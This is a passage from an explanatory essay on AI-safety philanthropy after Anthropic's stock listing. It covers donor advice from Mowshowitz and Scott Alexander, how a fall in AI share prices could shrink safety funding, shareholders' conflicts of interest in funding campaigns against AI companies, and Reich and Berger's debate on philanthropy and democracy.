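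Mowshowitz, who has become one of the most influential advisers in this field, wrote in *AI #196* that people now trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money". He did not have time to update his long annual list of nonprofits for Giving Tuesday, on 1 December, and planned a shorter account of his top choices, with a focus on Lightcone Commons (Mowshowitz, 2026). His 2025 list had advised donors to research large gifts thoroughly but do little research for small ones, because checking may not be worth the effort.

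The Giving Tuesday post opened with an appeal from Balsa Research, a small think tank he founded that wants to repeal the Jones Act, a law restricting which ships can carry goods between US ports. Balsa had spent about $60,000 on two teams of academics, neither of which produced meaningful results. A full-time analyst hired in Washington got results much faster than Balsa expected. This is one tiny organisation working on shipping law, but its experience supports Green-Lowe's argument for paying advocates.

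A few trusted advisers can help new donors avoid beginners' mistakes, but they can also spread their own mistakes widely. Mowshowitz has evaluated applications for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. If the same few evaluators all misjudge campaigning, adding more donors will not correct the error. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave his readers different advice in September. He thought billionaires had most of the obvious causes covered, and that ordinary donors could help most by giving to candidates and partisan groups that cannot accept some institutional money. He also recommended joining PauseAI, although he reported that its global and American organisations had recently split "acrimoniously".

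### What happens if AI shares fall

The value of these promises has already moved by billions of dollars. The founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the $111.50 opening price and $128 billion at the $95 that TechCrunch used. Investors were already worried about a bubble on the day of the listing, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The stock market fell so far the following week that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, who had resigned, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

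Chen first asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter, generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was not that low and reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model. Chen suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI. Effective altruists learned from Sam Bankman-Fried's collapse not to depend on one funder, but a hundred donors offer little more protection than one if they all hold Anthropic shares.

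Whether this is a disaster depends on why the shares fall. Another commenter suggested that it might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if the technology itself disappoints, but Chen also imagined the government shutting Anthropic down in favour of a rival's system. The danger would then remain, and much of the money for studying it would be gone. The Next Web made a similar argument about independent auditors, whose budgets would shrink just when the companies needed closer watching.

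If campaigners won a treaty that stopped companies from training more powerful models, it could shrink the fortunes of many donors who might have paid to defend it. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026. Its share price depends on investors expecting it to grow fast enough to pay, and such a treaty would make that much harder.

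Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares as soon as the rules allow and investing the money more safely, or by funding several years of a group's work at once. The Public Benefit Fund cannot easily do this, since Anthropic may add another 2% of its shares whenever its value passes certain thresholds, the first at about $124.50 a share. At that price, a 7% stake would be worth about $148 billion, more than twice the value of the original 5% at the offer price.

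### Campaigning against the companies that made donors rich

Donors who still hold shares have a reason to avoid funding campaigns that could lower the shares' value. As with Moskovitz's stake, pledging the shares to charity weakens this conflict of interest without removing it. Selling them ends it, but the founders cannot sell most of their shares before late 2027.

Some AI shareholders and employees have acted against their financial interest. Tallinn gave more than $1 million to PauseAI Global despite his early investment in Anthropic. AI company employees gave heavily to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whose laws bind those companies. Some staff at the leading companies want to hold their chief executives to the promises they made in September to slow down, and one organiser is trying to start a safety-focused union. These people are risking their jobs, which is better evidence of conviction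 than a donation.

The evidence on the other side is mostly a lack of gifts. No current Anthropic employee is publicly known to have given a large sum to PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI. Anthropic's own political spending supports transparency rules that it already favours, and the candidates its staff favour most want regulation rather than a halt. Employees may disagree with a halt, since people who thought nobody should build advanced AI would be unlikely to work there. The lack of known gifts could therefore reflect either self-interest or sincere belief, and any anonymous gifts would be missing from the public record.

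The company's position makes the conflict less stark. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On listing day he said that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An Anthropic employee could therefore fund a campaign for a slowdown that covers every company and still be following the chief executive's stated views. But a donor with Anthropic shares who funded a campaign against Anthropic alone would be paying for pressure on the source of their own wealth. Campaigners called a protest at the company on the day of the listing, and a coalition of advocacy groups is suing it and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In November Rob Wiblin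 of 80,000 Hours (2026) argued that putting pressure on AI companies, from outside or within, had become a real job.

### Reich's democratic objection

Reich objects mainly to the power of big philanthropy, which he defines as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He thinks citizens should scrutinise it before they feel grateful for it. Someone with a large fortune can turn a passing idea into a school programme, while everyone else can only vote or write to a representative. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost. Berger himself said a donor in the top tax bracket may get a subsidy of nearly two to one. Reich accepts philanthropy that pays for long experiments and then asks the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt those that work, but he thinks the risk of plutocracy grows as donors try to change public policy.

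Berger answered that rich donors, like anyone else who gives, are trying to improve the world according to their own idea of the good, and he thought Reich left too little room for that freedom. He added that democracies neglect people who cannot vote in them. A malaria vaccine helps children who have no say in American elections, and new housing helps people who have not yet moved to the city. Reich rejected the first argument, saying that wanting to act on one's values does not entitle anyone to tax subsidies and limited accountability.

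Berger's reply is strong for malaria but weaker for AI policy, where the donors want the US government to write rules for Americans. The donors can still answer that people in other countries would also suffer from an AI catastrophe and have no vote on American AI law, and that large majorities of voters already favour regulation. Reich's test does not clearly favour quiet work over campaigning. A public campaign has to persuade many people before it gets a law, while an expert adviser may change a bill that few voters have heard of. Reich put partisan spending in a separate category, political giving, which gets no tax deduction. Money for fellows in congressional offices and the research that informs them is deductible, so it is closer to what he objects to than money for a super PAC is.
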